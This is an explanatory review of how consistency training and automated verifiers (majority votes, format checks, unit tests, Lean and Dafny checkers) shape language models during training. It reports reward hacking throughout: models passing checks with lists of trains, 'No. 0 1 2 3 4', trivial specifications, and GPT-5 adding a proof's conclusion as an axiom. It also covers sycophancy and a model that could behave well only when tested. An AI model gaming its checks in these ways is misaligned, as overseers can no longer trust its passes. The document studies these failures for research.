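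Training on majority votes also helped on problems where the original model's vote was wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps and then tested it on the hardest MATH-500 problems, which it had not trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the original model would get right by chance.

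These results are compatible with the collapses. Once a model starts answering 0 to every question, an extreme case of systematic error, its wrong votes all push in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues also trained for far fewer steps than the 400 or more after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall. Even over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They don't claim that training on votes and training on correct answers lead to the same result, and in their own runs, training on correct answers produced the better model.

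### Agreement as a check before and after training

In the same experiment, agreement overstated accuracy by more after a model was trained on it. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same problems, one with majority votes and one with correct answers. At the start, the share of solutions that agreed with the vote was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Training on votes widened this gap to 15 points, while training on correct answers left it at 9 to 10.

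The gap between agreement and accuracy equals the share of solutions that agree with the vote but are wrong, minus the share that are correct but outvoted. Wrong solutions that agreed with the vote therefore made up at least 9% of all solutions before training on votes and at least 15% afterwards. The gap does not give the detection rate, and it may have grown partly because fewer correct solutions were outvoted. But agreement did overstate accuracy by more after training, and only in the copy that trained on votes.

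After training, testers also had less to gain from sampling many answers and taking a vote. On MATH-500, training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points but that of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6, so the advantage of voting shrank by about 21 points. Training on correct answers instead raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points, so the advantage shrank by about 16. Much of the shrinkage came from single answers catching up with what the vote could already do.

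### Keeping disagreement alive

Developers can try to prevent collapse by rewarding exploration, meaning anything that keeps a model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong this incentive must be. Their mathematical model of training on one question includes a pull towards giving all *n* possible answers equally often. If the strength of the pull is below 1/*n*, the answers always collapse onto one, almost always the initial favourite. If it is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), they never collapse. With ten possible answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28, and in between the outcome depends on how dominant the favourite is at the start.

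Another method pays a bonus for rare answers. If *N* of the *G* samples give a certain answer, each of them earns an extra −*c* log(*N*/*G*), where *c* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose seven of eight samples agree and one differs. The seven earn 1 for agreeing plus a bonus of *c* log(8/7), and the other earns only a bonus of *c* log 8. The lone answer comes out ahead if

c log 8 − c log(8/7) = c log 7 > 1,

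which requires *c* to be above 0.514. In GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, this holds only if the developer adds the bonus before the division. Added afterwards, it must be two to three times as large.

They tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the original model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed after 200 steps, meaning that at least 95% of samples gave the same answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to 0% to 2%, while adding it after the division made no clear difference. The table shows how often a single answer was correct, how often at least one of 32 samples was correct, and how often a separately trained grading model picked a correct sample from the 32.

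| | Single answer | At least one of 32 correct | Grader's choice from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority vote | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The 48.1% is just below the 50% ceiling for a model that converges on the answers it gave most often at first. Training on votes made single answers more accurate, but the grader chose worse answers than it had with the untrained model, because a grader can't pick a correct answer that the model no longer gives.

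The bonus preserved more correct answers but eliminated nearly all the gain in single-answer accuracy. It also left disagreement for a tester to find, because the most common answer now had 56% to 67% of the samples on average. But Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model of a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes which answers are more common than others. A wrong answer that starts out as the most common will therefore still win the vote, even though such exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples.

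### Consistency training on misbehaving models

Consistency training is also meant to fix faults of behaviour. A common one is sycophancy, where a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether it does so. They used 108 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a certain fault, built on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each one of four faults:

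- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits the way a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the expected test results.
- **Emergent misalignment:** after training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, the model misbehaves more broadly.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model judges restaurant reviews partly by irrelevant words such as "ambiance".
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

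They then applied seven consistency training methods. Five select or revise a model's own responses and then fine-tune the model on them. For example, one keeps the response the model gives the highest probability, another keeps answers that stay the same in different formats, and another asks the model to improve its draft. The other two use pairs of prompts, one of which contains a misleading cue such as the user's wrong answer. They train the model to react to the prompt with the cue as it does to the one without it, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations.

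| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased, all methods | Mean change, matching outputs | Mean change, matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs, though the groups they report add up to 682. Much of the success against reward hacking came from the two paired-prompt methods, which reduced it in 39 of 40 runs. By the published counts, the other five methods together reduced reward hacking in about 53% of runs, hardly better than chance, and emergent misalignment in about 64%. Every method raised sycophancy more often than it lowered it.

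Africa and Mani prove that generating *k* responses and keeping the one with the highest score increases misalignment if responses with higher scores are more likely to be misaligned, and that a larger *k* increases it further. If responses with higher scores are less likely to be misaligned, selection reduces misalignment. Suppose 40% of a model's responses are sycophantic and these always score higher than the honest ones. The best of three is then sycophantic unless all three are honest, so the rate rises to 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%. If sycophantic responses always score lower, the rate falls to 0.4³ ≈ 6%.

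Developers can apply this result before training by checking whether the score rises or falls with misalignment. In most of the experiments it did neither. In one example, the rate of reward hacking stayed between 47% and 56% in every tenth of the responses, from the lowest-scoring to the highest. Selecting responses by score should therefore have had little effect, but reward hacking often changed a lot, and it fell about as much when there was only one response to choose from. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from fine-tuning on a new set of responses, regardless of which ones the method selects.

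A control experiment supports this for reward hacking but not for sycophancy. Fine-tuning models on their single most likely response, without selection, reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Choosing the most confident response raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and revising drafts raised it by 7.8. So selection and revision seem to affect sycophancy, although the paper reports a significant paired difference from the control for only one method, the comparison of formats.

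Sycophancy appears to be a more stable fault than reward hacking. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model responded to the same prompts, their responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

The effect of consistency training also depends on the starting model, as it did for majority votes. It raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama models without instruction tuning but left it about the same (−0.2) in the instruction-tuned versions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports better results on sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), using three families of ordinary aligned models. These models usually answer honestly when the prompt has no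 misleading cue, so training them to answer the same way with the cue spreads the honest behaviour. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often behaved sycophantically even without the cue, so the same training spread that behaviour instead.

Africa and Mani measured how often the models misbehaved, and did not test whether a consistency check could still detect the misbehavior. But the pattern is a bad sign for such checks, because the training tended to remove the faults that vary between samples or prompts, which these checks can find, and to strengthen the stable one, which they are likely to miss.

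### Are consistent models easier to oversee?

Pres and colleagues know of this result and still recommend consistency training, partly for safety. They want a model's actions to be consistent with each other and with how the model describes them. A model trained to describe its behaviour accurately might report that it intends to deceive, which would save auditors a long search for evidence. They also expect deception to become harder to keep up as the rules cover more situations, because a deceptive model would have to fit its story to all of them.

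The two wrong answers of 0 give this argument some support. Agreement between final answers did not reveal the errors, but a rule connecting the reasoning to the final answer would have. However, nobody had trained the model on that rule, so the example does not show that the rule would still reveal errors after such training.

None of the experiments above tested whether consistency training makes deception harder to sustain. Africa and Mani expect deception to be a coherent fault like sycophancy, and consistency training made sycophancy worse. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that strong pressure to be consistent may lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They also concede that consistent explanations are not necessarily honest, and that plausible explanations easily persuade people.

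The evidence is clearer on their warning about useless solutions, since Qwen2.5-3B ended up with one, answering 0 every time. As one remedy, they suggest applying consistency training last, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shafayat and colleagues used such a penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and their model still collapsed. Hwang and Hwang estimate, from a rough comparison, that this weight is far too small to prevent collapse. A heavier penalty might prevent it but would also limit the changes that correct the model's errors.

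## Program checks and proof checkers as rewards

A model trained on its own majority vote can raise its reward by changing the majority answer. It can't do this when a program outside the model computes the reward by running code on test cases, checking the format of a text or comparing a final answer with a stored one. Most RLVR uses verifiers of this kind.

These programs still test only part of what the developer wants, and a model can pass them while neglecting the rest. In some experiments, models learned to exploit this gap within a few hundred training steps, while in another the gap made almost no measurable difference. Proof checkers differ in that a proof that passes does establish the statement it proves, but the statement may not fully express what the developer wants.

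### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, for example by colour, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the directions. A verifier applies the rule to the trains and accepts it if the rule picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones.

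Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier also accepts "train 0 goes east", which only repeats the puzzle. The verifier can't simply compare the answer with a reference solution, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

Helff and colleagues told the two kinds of answer apart by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. If train 0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but the list refers to a train that no longer exists. This is a symmetry rule, like the one about rotated chess boards. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names but failed with the new ones.

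Each model was tested on 1,000 puzzles. The table covers the hardest 250, and its last two columns can be calculated from the first two if we take the renaming test as the standard of correctness.

| Model | Genuine solutions (approx.) | Shortcuts | Original check: detection rate | Original check: error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 125 | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 110 | 59 | 58% | 35% |
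| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 58 | 18 | 91% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 8 | 184 | 24% | 96% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 35 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The same check was therefore almost perfect on one model's answers and nearly useless on another's. GPT-5-nano passed the check on about three-quarters of these puzzles, almost always with a list.

Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the published counts by difficulty add up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra computation to find ways around the verifier. Genuine solutions also rose, from about 548 at low effort to 795 at high, so most of the increase in passes was real. But because shortcuts also passed, a pass at high effort was weaker evidence that the model had solved the puzzle.

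The models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, took no shortcuts. The contrast with RLVR-trained models is imperfect, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models trained with RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

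A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo-3-7B on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the stricter verifier that renames the objects. In the first run, the rewards calculated with each verifier rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's reward then kept rising while the stricter verifier's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

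The stricter check prevented the shortcuts that the weak one produced. These results come from one kind of puzzle, and the training experiment used one small model. The second run also shows only that the two checks agreed. A model could still avoid finding the pattern by describing each eastbound train in full ("has a short red car and a long blue one") instead of naming it, and that list would still pass after the trains were renamed.

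### Exactly five numbers

Format constraints are even easier to check. IFBench, a benchmark of constraint types absent from the models' training, adds a condition such as "include exactly five numbers" to an ordinary request. A program checks only the condition. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked to explain something under this condition, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2026) had language models rate how well such responses answer the request. That response scored 2.00 out of 10. Without the condition, the same model's response to the same request scored 9.33.

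They then used the program's result as the reward to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. On average over these five settings, the satisfaction rate on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When a model failed the condition before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Even when it passed both times, quality fell by 1.26 points.

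The program made no mistakes here, because the responses that passed did satisfy their conditions. But satisfying the condition did not mean following the instruction well. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures instruction following by IFBench's satisfaction score alone.

Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, a condition *c* and a response *y*,

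p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The verifier rewards the first factor, the probability that the response meets the condition. It does not measure the second, the probability of the response given the request alone. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is very likely to meet the condition but is a very unlikely response to the request.

Their correction, CALIF, brings the second factor back within limits. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the condition and once without. It then calculates each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), given only the request. The answer written with the condition sets a lower bound, and the answer written without it sets an upper bound. During training, a response whose log-probability lies between the bounds earns the verifier's reward plus a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one condition. A response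 below the lower bound earns only the verifier's reward, and a response above the upper bound earns nothing.

With CALIF, the average satisfaction rate rose to 34.64% and quality was 4.59, slightly above its starting point. The models gained less than half as much in satisfaction as with the verifier alone, which suggests that much of the larger gain came from neglecting the request. Results for the smallest model show why both bounds matter:

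| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Satisfaction | Quality | Log-probability given the request | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Verifier plus a direct reward for probability | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

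When the model was trained on the verifier alone, the log-probability fell sharply along with quality, so it would have been a good warning sign. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded it directly, it rose while quality fell further. The model wrote long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable and therefore probable. The log-probability stopped indicating quality once training pushed it up without limit, but it stayed useful as a reward with a ceiling.

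Penalizing the model for moving away from the original was a poor substitute, because satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00% when the penalty was heavy enough to preserve quality. Yoon and colleagues also tried rewarding answers that a language model rated highly. This usually gave better quality scores than CALIF, but the training used the same rating instructions as the evaluation. On three other benchmarks with more varied criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for training on the verifier alone.

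### Tests that accept wrong programs

The gaps in ordinary software tests are less uniform. MBPP, a standard collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, which some wrong programs pass. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these gaps affect training, having publicly preregistered the main hypotheses and the analysis. Copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B trained on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps. Some received rewards based on the original tests, and others received rewards based on the extra tests in MBPP+, which has about 105 per exercise.

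The choice of tests made almost no difference to what the models learned. On new exercises, the models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the largest difference that would count as harmless. The difference was also within that margin for two other small models.

This was true even though the weak tests were unsound. They gave 8.37 points more reward than the strong ones, and Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or time limits. Zhang first estimated that 69% were wrong, but lowered the figure as the audit found more of these faults, so even a suite of a hundred tests is an imperfect standard.

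But training didn't make false passes much more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. By sampling 16 programs per exercise before training, Zhang could predict fairly well which exercises would reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). On exercises where this audit found a gap, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

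In this experiment, a pass was about as informative after training as before. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short exercises. Zhang trained two of the models for twice as long and again found no growth in the error rate after a pass, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest increase. Xu and colleagues, however, trained a larger model on harder programming problems and found that GRPO raised this error rate.

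One likely reason for the difference from the train puzzles is that a single trick, listing the trains, earned full reward on every puzzle, so each success made the trick more likely on all the others. The wrong Python programs shared no such trick. On the exercise that produced them most persistently, all 55 were different. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that majority votes largely cancelled out unrelated errors but not systematic ones. If this explanation is right, the number of wrong answers a check accepts matters less than whether one strategy can produce them all.

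### Language models as verifiers

Programs that compare a final answer with a stored one sometimes reject correct answers, whereas weak tests accept wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, examined three widely used programs for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of an unfamiliar format. For example, a program may not recognise 0.5π as 90°. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Rejections of correct answers were more common with stronger models.

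A language model can recognise more of these equivalent answers, so Huang and colleagues had one review the answers that the program rejected. With a small general-purpose model as the reviewer, the trained model reached an average accuracy of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when it was trained with the program alone.

They then trained the reviewer for its task, which made it better at judging a fixed set of answers but worse as a reward. The model in training found patterns that the reviewer wrongly accepted, and the model's best average accuracy was 55.6%. In separate tests, empty characters and garbled text were enough to fool reviewers that, like this one, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Reviewers that give only a verdict were much harder to fool.

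### What a proof checker establishes

In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a precise statement and a proof of it, and a small proof checker called the kernel checks that every step is valid. Unlike a passed test, a valid proof guarantees that the statement is true, so if the kernel works correctly, it never passes a false statement.

However hard training pushes a model to get proofs accepted, an accepted proof still shows that its statement is true. A rejected proof shows very little, because a true statement can have many failed proofs. For ordinary rules, the inference that survives training is instead from a violation to an error.

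The largest example so far is the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody had to read every line to verify it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they certified the result within a day because the formal statement was correct, the code compiled, it proved that exact statement, and the proof was valid. Experts had already vetted the statement, which came from Lean's main library, Mathlib. The communities copied it into a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

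The guarantee depends on the checker, which is also a program and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used for the Riemann proof, reports that discoveries of such bugs spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. In principle, a model under training could learn to exploit one. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, and Breitner's is formally verified.

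A proof can pass the checker even if the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for translating informal mathematics into Lean, lists four requirements for a translation. Lean can check that the code is valid and that the proof has no gaps. The other two requirements, that the formal theorem matches the informal one and that the proof follows the original argument, need a judge.

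Even mathematicians can be unsure what a problem means. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 728 in a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The problem was vaguely worded, and according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), it was unclear whether the proof had settled the version Erdős intended. A second proof two days later resolved the matter.

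### Trivial specifications

The same gap appears in formal software verification. In the programming language Dafny, a specification states what a piece of code requires of its inputs (the precondition) and what it guarantees about its result (the postcondition). The verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition.

The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used Dafny's verification results as a reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model received 618 programming tasks with their specifications and had to write the code. The reward was 1 for code that passed verification, 0.1 for code that only compiled, and 0 if the model altered the specification. The model's average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

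Some of the improvement came from weak specifications. One task had a postcondition that required only a result of at least zero, and the model returned 0. Another task was to calculate an area, and the model called a helper function in the specification that already did so. Dafny correctly verified that both programs met their specifications. The thesis examined only five tasks in this way, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was genuine. To filter out weak specifications, the thesis used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate those in a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept 1,149.

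A model has much more freedom if it writes the specification itself. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, gave models finished code and rewarded them for specifications that Dafny could verify. The share that passed rose significantly, but the quality of the specifications kept falling. The models left out guarantees that were hard to prove and kept trivial ones. For a sorting program, a trivial guarantee would be "the output is as long as the input", which is true and easy to prove but doesn't mention order.

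Yan and colleagues countered this with a further reward, which compares the model's specification with a reference. It has two conditions:

- the model's precondition must allow every input that the reference allows;
- on those inputs, the model's postcondition must imply the reference's postcondition.

Dafny can prove both, so this check is as rigorous as the first. The extra reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly reduced the share of specifications that passed. However, the check guarantees only that a specification is at least as strong as the reference, and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the references.

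The first condition rules out a familiar trick in which a model writes a precondition that no input satisfies, such as "requires false" in Dafny. With such a precondition, the verifier accepts any postcondition, because it is vacuously satisfied. The opposite trick is to write the postcondition "ensures true", which holds whatever the code does.

*SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for either, because an empty specification that passes could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and a model may then settle on empty ones early and take a long time to recover. Such filters catch only the crudest cases, and a requirement such as "the result is at least zero" would get through.

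Trivial specifications also turn up in evaluation data. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many of its machine-generated tasks had preconditions or postconditions that made the programs trivial to verify. It had a language model judge each task five times and kept the 67 that the model approved by majority vote.

### When one model writes both the statement and the proof

Models with this freedom don't always misuse it. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. It translates the premises into Lean as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation. A model could cheat by adding the conclusion to the axioms.

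When the models did everything in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. When the models answered "true" or "false", they were right 94% to 98% of the time, and when they found no proof, they usually said so. Kim and colleagues then pressed the models harder by asking for separate proofs that the conclusion was true and that it was false. The two attempts should not both succeed if the translation is faithful and the premises are consistent. This requirement is a version of the negation rule, and the models rarely broke it. On one of the two datasets, both attempts succeeded for 7 to 11 of 203 problems, and most of those problems already had contradictory premises.

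The results were worse when the models worked in two stages, first writing the axioms and then proving the conclusion from them without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 cases. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these, and in 59 GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added anything but sometimes mistranslated the premises in a way that made the proof easy.

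One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The problem omits a fact the proof needs, that those games took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial, and answered "true". GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" even though Lean had accepted the proof.

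Comparing the two stages catches GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations, which were there from the start. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed this failure, and they warn that some correct answers may rest on unfaithful translations that nobody noticed. They did not train either model, so their results show how two existing models behave with a proof checker, but not what would happen if its verdict were the reward. Yan and colleagues did use the verdict as the reward, and specifications became weaker in their experiment.

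It therefore matters who controls the statement. When someone other than the model sets it, as with the Riemann hypothesis, the model can pass only by proving it. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested how much a correct specification helps AI agents fix faults in real software. Agents that wrote their own specifications and verified their code against them did no better than agents that didn't. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the agents solved between 94.0% and 96.2% of the problems, depending on the verification tool, up from 85.0%.

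## Why the training record cannot reveal the errors a rule accepts

Helff and colleagues found the shortcuts in the train puzzles by running a second, stricter check, and Zhang found the wrong Python programs the same way. A developer who trains on a rule may have no such check, only a record of the model's answers and whether the rule accepted each one. Moya and colleagues proved that this record alone cannot reveal the errors a rule accepts. They also worked out when these errors become more common during training, and designed a correction that uses outside judgements of correctness.

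### When accepted errors gain share

They sort a model's possible answers into correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). The acceptance *p* is the probability that an answer passes, so it is also the average reward. As before, *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

This sorting assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer (it has no false negatives), as a true logical rule does. The only unknown is then how many accepted answers are wrong.

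A correct answer and an accepted error earn the same reward, so the training objective is indifferent between them. Training can still shift the balance. To find out which way, Moya and colleagues treat training as a gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction *g* that raises acceptance fastest. Let s_G be the gradient of the log-probability of giving a correct answer, and define s_H and s_N in the same way for the other two groups. The log odds of an error among accepted answers, z = log(q/(1 − q)), then change at the rate

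dz/dt = (s_H − s_G) · g.

Errors therefore gain share if a step that raises acceptance raises their log-probability by more than that of correct answers. Because the probabilities of the three groups sum to one, *g* equals p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H − s_N]. Substituting this gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The error rate after a pass rises exactly when the bracket is positive. Its second term, the hack bias ("hack" is the paper's word for an accepted error), is never negative. It grows with *q* because errors that make up more of the accepted answers also receive more of the reward. The first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour errors over correct answers. If it is negative, it counteracts the bias.

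The value of *q* can rise without correct answers becoming less common, because acceptance rises as well. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q), which falls only when p × dq/dt is greater than (1 − q) × dp/dt.

### One question with three answers

In the simplest case, the model faces one question with one answer from each group, and each answer has its own logit. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so

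dz/dt = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Errors become a larger share of the accepted answers only if they already make up more than half of them. Training raises the logit of each accepted answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the more common answer's logit rises faster.

Moya and colleagues give this rate in an equivalent form. The two runs below follow from their equations but are not in their paper. Run A starts with 30% correct answers and 10% accepted errors, and run B starts with 10% correct answers and 30% accepted errors.

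| Answers that pass | A: correct | A: accepted errors | A: error after a pass | B: correct | B: accepted errors | B: error after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 17.8% | 12.5% | 57.5% | 82.2% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 99% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% |

The acceptance rate follows the same curve in both runs, but a pass becomes good evidence of correctness in run A and good evidence of error in run B. The detection rate falls in both runs, from 86% to 20% in A and from 67% to 1% in B.

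In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) likewise found in a simplified model of GRPO that the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually dominates the other correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same result in a small simulation with three correct outputs. The effect requires only that the answers receive equal rewards, so an error that the rule accepts should dominate in the same way if it starts with the highest probability.

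Rad and colleagues also studied verifiers that make random mistakes. As long as such a verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, training eliminates the wrong answers, and the noise only slows learning. But a logical rule that accepts a wrong answer accepts it every time, so that answer receives the same reward as a correct one.

A penalty for moving away from the original model changes the outcome. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy under such a penalty. That policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward. Two accepted answers get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change, and run A would keep its 25% error rate among accepted answers.

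Even if training doesn't change the share of passes that are wrong on each question, the average over many questions can get worse. Suppose a model passes 80% of the time on an easy question, with 5% of those passes wrong, and 10% of the time on a hard one, with half of them wrong. Over both questions, 10% of passes are wrong. If training raises both pass rates to nearly 100%, about 27.5% of passes are wrong, because the hard question now accounts for half of them.

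### How shared parameters move the threshold

In a real network, the answers share parameters instead of each having a separate logit. Raising the probability of one answer therefore changes the others, and the threshold for *q* can be far from one half.

Moya and colleagues showed this with a small model that had four shared parameters, eight questions and 16 answers per group for each question. Numerical features described each answer, and on the feature that separated the groups, correct answers averaged −1 and accepted errors +1. The researchers changed only the rejected answers' position on that feature. Every run started with two-thirds of answers accepted and 30% of those wrong, which made the initial hack bias 1.2. The thresholds in the table follow from the growth condition at the start of training.

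| Average feature of rejected answers | Leakage | Errors gain share if *q* exceeds | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | 0% | rise briefly, then fall |
| −0.5 | −1 | 25% | rise, then fall |
| +0.5 | −3 | 75% | rise throughout |

In the first row, the correct answers lie between the rejected answers and the errors, so moving from rejected to correct answers also leads towards the errors. In the last row, the rejected answers lie close to the errors, so moving away from both leads towards the correct answers. The rule, the initial acceptance and the initial error rate were the same in all three cases, so none of these could have predicted the outcome.

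Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found similar differences in language models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to add and subtract decimals, using a correct verifier altered to also accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct solutions, and their accuracy levelled off below what they reached with an accurate verifier. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code with an invented output, such as −33.054 where the correct result was 79.637, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers.

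Shared parameters can also keep *q* constant. If s_H equals s_G, both terms in the bracket are zero. This might explain why the share of wrong programs among rewarded ones hardly changed in Zhang's experiment. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, so whatever made the model produce more of them may have made it produce more correct programs too. Zhang did not measure the gradients, so this is a guess.

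### Three things the record cannot do

Moya and colleagues assume in their proofs that the record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step, and anything a monitor could calculate from these. The verdicts are the record's only information about correctness.

Suppose two worlds are identical except that all the accepted answers are correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training starts from the same model and uses the same random numbers in both, so the first prompt and answer are the same. The rule gives the same verdict, which leads to the same update and therefore to the same second prompt and answer. The two records stay identical however long training continues. An alarm that uses only the record must go off in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate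 in the first.

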